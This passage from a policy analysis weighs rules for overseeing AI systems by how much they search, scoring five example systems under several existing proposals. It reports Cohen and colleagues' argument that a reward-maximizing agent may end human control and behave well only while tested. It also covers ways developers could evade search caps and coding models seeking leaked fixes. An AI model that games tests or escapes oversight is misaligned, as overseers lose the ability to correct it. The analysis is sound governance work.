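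These numbers come from a simulation, but real models also miss their own errors. Han cites a study of 14 open models that missed, on average, 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, although they caught the same errors when they came from outside. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that taking a majority vote among judges raises the rate of false acceptances if most wrong answers fool most judges. Han recommends a different kind of check, such as a model from another family or a tool that tests the answer directly. An oversight rule should therefore give a developer little credit for having the same model check an answer ten times.

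### Existing proposals

The existing proposals closest to a rule based on search concern planning, sequences of actions, or the potential for harm. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes prohibiting developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". According to the host of the Center for AI Policy's podcast, the paper defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period.

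Cohen and colleagues argue that if people can withhold reward from an agent built to maximize it, the agent has a strong incentive to end their control over it when it gets the chance. Testing is unlikely to reveal this, because a test that offers a real chance to escape human control is dangerous, and a capable agent may recognize a fake one and behave well until its release. They therefore want strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents, and they propose mandatory reporting.

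The definition does not include how many plans an agent compares. Cohen suggested deciding which agents are too capable by listing dangerous abilities and estimating the resources and training needed to produce them, with training compute as a crude measure. Systems that purely imitate humans could be exempt. Cohen accepted that the rule would stop some harmless systems, because nobody yet knows how to separate them from dangerous ones.

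The proposal is aimed at agents that behave well only when they know they are being measured. A search rule handles these agents badly because the Bonferroni calculation depends on a measured error rate, which is a poor guide to how they behave at other times. However, the proposal's boundary is hard to apply to current language models, which first learn to imitate human text and then train on rewards, a combination Cohen called an "unholy hybrid". An agent can also search extensively without planning far ahead. Cohen designed one agent that works in a sealed room and pursues only the reward it receives before the door opens. However much it searched, it would gain nothing from effects outside the room.

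Osogami's proposal is closer to a search rule, because it would cap the number of actions an agent may take in a row without a human. A developer would give the regulator a list of permitted actions, a maximum length, and evidence that shorter sequences had been safe. The cap could count only actions with outside effects, such as contacting people or calling another company's software. When several agents work together, the cap would cover all their connected actions.

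A cap of this kind suits the research agent, but it is based on the assumption that each action is harmless by itself because designers can remove the dangerous ones beforehand. A single payment or hazardous answer can do harm. The cap would also miss best-of-n in an isolated container, where 1,000 attempts may lead to only one outside action, submitting the winner.

Narayanan and Nagaraj's 2026 materiality score is meant to show how much harm an agent could do:

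score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool complexity

Impact is scored from 1 to 10. Autonomy is scored from 1, where a human approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. Each tool adds between 0.5 points, for reading internal data, and 5 points, for irreversible actions such as wire transfers. The tool total is capped at 20, so the highest possible score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in the top tier and get the strictest testing, including attempts to hijack them with malicious instructions. Agents that score below 15.2 are in the bottom tier and need only checks on their outputs.

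The ceiling on how much tools can add to an agent's score keeps a harmless agent with 60 read-only tools in the bottom tier, with a score of 9.2. More tools can still raise an agent's tier by themselves, although Narayanan and Nagaraj say they never can. In one of their own examples, an agent that values collateral scores 12.6 without its tools and 15.8 with them, which moves it into the middle tier.

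The formula has a bigger gap for a rule about search: it counts the tools registered to an agent, but not how often the agent uses them. A coding agent gets the same score whether it makes three attempts or 1,000. But Narayanan and Nagaraj require a new validation whenever somebody changes an agent's instructions or underlying model, and a bank could easily require one when the search budget increases too.

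The EU AI Act has a similar gap. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its intended use, so a larger search budget would not change the class. The EU has also delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### The five test systems compared

The table shows roughly how strictly each of the five test systems would be overseen under each measure, assuming the coding agent works in an isolated container.

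| Measure | Chess engine | Single payment | Coding agent, 1,000 attempts | Single hazardous answer | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level | Medium | Low | High | Low | High |
| Capability score | Low | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | High | Depends on the model |
| Search amount | High | Low | High | Low | High |
| Optimization power, compared with no search | High | Low | High | Low | Unclear |
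| Search breadth | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Self-directed pursuit | High | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Osogami's action count | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Cohen and colleagues' ban | No | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Materiality score (out of 38) | 3 | 6.8 or 26 | 13.2 | 3 or 30 | 30.4 |

The materiality scores depend partly on judgement. The payment assistant, with an impact of 8, scores 6.8 if the user's instruction counts as approval of the payment and 26 if it does not. The hazardous answer scores 3 if the model is classed as a system that only retrieves information, and 30 if its impact rating reflects the harm the answer could do.

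A rule based only on the amount of search would put the chess engine under strict oversight, although all it can do is make a legal move. It would give the lightest oversight to the payment, which could send someone's savings to the wrong account, and to the hazardous answer, which could help someone make a weapon. It would correctly be strict with the coding agent, which several of the other measures treat leniently. The amount of search is therefore useful, but using nothing else would get three of the five systems wrong.

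### Combining search with other measures

Multiplying the amount of search by the stakes would keep the chess engine from being overseen too strictly, because its stakes are close to zero. The payment and the hazardous answer would still get too little oversight, because one attempt at high stakes gives a much smaller product than 1,000 attempts at moderate stakes. A better rule would have separate triggers, any one of which is enough to tighten oversight.

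1. Capability: if a model can give seriously dangerous help in a single answer, the safeguards for that ability apply however little it searches.
2. Irreversible actions: a person or an independent check approves a payment, deletion or publication before it happens, even if the system considered only one option.
3. Reach: the agent can use only listed systems and tools, and its attempts run in isolation unless somebody has approved their outside effects. A new tool or connection requires a new assessment.
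4. Search: the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that an attempt is bad and passes the checker, must stay below an allowed risk. The higher the stakes, the lower the allowed risk.

A developer who fails the fourth test can reduce the number of attempts, improve the checker, or have someone independent review the attempt it selects. If the attempts themselves affect the outside world, the checker runs too late to prevent harm, so the calculation has to use the chance that an attempt causes it.

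Genetics also has a precedent for varying the allowed risk. *Genetic architecture of band neutrophil fraction in Iceland* tested about 34 million variants and divided the 5% unequally among them. Each of the 9,147 variants with the highest predicted impact got a threshold of 2.4 in 10 million, and each of the 27 million in the lowest category got 7.4 in 10 billion. The thresholds for all the variants still add up to about 5%.

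Geneticists apply a more lenient threshold to high-impact variants because those variants are more likely to have a real effect. An overseer would also vary the threshold, but would make it stricter where the impact is higher. For example, a company might allow an overall risk of 1% for an internal tool and 0.01% for software that moves money. If the AI made 1,000 attempts, the checker for the payment software could pass at most one in 10 million bad attempts.

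The combined rule gives sensible results for all five systems. It requires nothing of the chess engine, because the engine's worst result is a lost game. The payment needs confirmation because it is irreversible. The capability threshold covers the hazardous answer. The coding agent fails the search test because it makes 1,000 attempts per search, each with a 0.2% chance of producing a wrong fix that passes the checker, so a search produces two such fixes on average. Its developer can cap the search at five attempts, build a much better checker, or pay for a careful review of the fix the agent selects.

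Nobody can estimate the research agent's chance of causing harm per attempt, because nobody has listed what it might try. The company would have to limit what the agent can do before applying the search test, perhaps by letting it read websites freely but requiring approval for every message and purchase. These limits would make the agent less useful, but without them the company has no basis for saying how much search is safe.

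Someone still has to choose how much risk to allow, and Stroebl and colleagues suggest another way to do it. They weigh the benefit of a correct solution against the harm of a wrong one that passes the tests, and find the number of attempts with the best expected result. When a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computation was free. When the harm was large enough, the best number was zero.

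The same calculation works for the earlier mix of half easy and half hard bugs. If a wrong fix costs four times what a correct one is worth, the best limit is seven attempts. At 100 times, the best limit is one. Early attempts solve most of the easy bugs, and later ones mainly add wrong fixes for the hard bugs. This method is better than a fixed risk limit when a company can put a price on mistakes, but it is a poor guide when the mistakes harm other people.

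### Evasion

The simplest way around a limit of 1,000 attempts is to run two searches of 900. Counting attempts per task instead of per run would catch this, as long as someone can tell that both searches had the same purpose. Counting attempts where they are scored would also catch several agents that use the same tests. Neither method would catch two companies working separately on the same problem, and Osogami admits having no solution for agents that end up collaborating by chance.

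Geneticists reduce this problem by holding large and small studies to the same threshold. Dudbridge and Gusnanto argue that the correction should reflect the whole genome, not just the variants that one study tested. A laboratory therefore gains nothing by splitting a study into parts. A regulator could similarly set one standard for the checkers used in a type of task, based on the largest search that anyone is likely to run. But someone who makes three attempts would then need a checker good enough for thousands.

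Developers could also move the search into training, where an overseer who counts attempts would not see it. The capability and reach triggers would still apply to the resulting model, which is another reason not to rely on the search trigger alone.

### The cost of checking and logging

A limit on total inference compute would discourage developers from checking their results, because having a second model review an answer also uses compute. The fourth trigger avoids this because checking the same candidate again does not count as another attempt, and a good check lowers the chance that a bad candidate passes. But if the agent sees the verdict and revises its answer, the revision counts as a new attempt.

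People cannot oversee a long search by reading a small sample of its log. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates how many claims a reviewer must check in a document if half of all documents contain two false claims. To be 80% confident that a document that passes has no false claims, the reviewer must check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. By the same calculation, a reviewer looking for two harmful actions in a log of 1,000 would have to read about 500 entries. Software would have to do most of this reading, and it may miss the same problems as the agent.

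Full logs also create a privacy problem, because the seven-year record that Narayanan and Nagaraj describe would contain whatever the agent's tools returned, including customers' messages and account details. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act already deals poorly with agents that carry personal data between people's private and working lives. A developer could keep the counts and the list of reachable systems for years but delete the logs' contents after a few weeks, unless an alarm had gone off. But counts reveal little about what an agent was trying to do, and would not have shown that Gui's coding models were looking for leaked repairs.

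Some searches make a result safer. A coding agent might spend another 500 attempts looking for a fix that changes fewer files, or a planning system might find a legitimate route to a goal after rejecting several harmful ones. A flat cap on attempts would stop both searches. The combined rule allows a longer search when the checker is good enough, and it would hardly limit the search for a proof if the proof checker were reliable.

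A cap on search may reduce performance only slightly when the checker is weak. In *Large Language Monkeys*, three ways of choosing among a model's answers to mathematics problems stopped improving at around 100 samples. The samples eventually included a correct answer to more than 95% of the problems, but the selection methods often failed to choose it.
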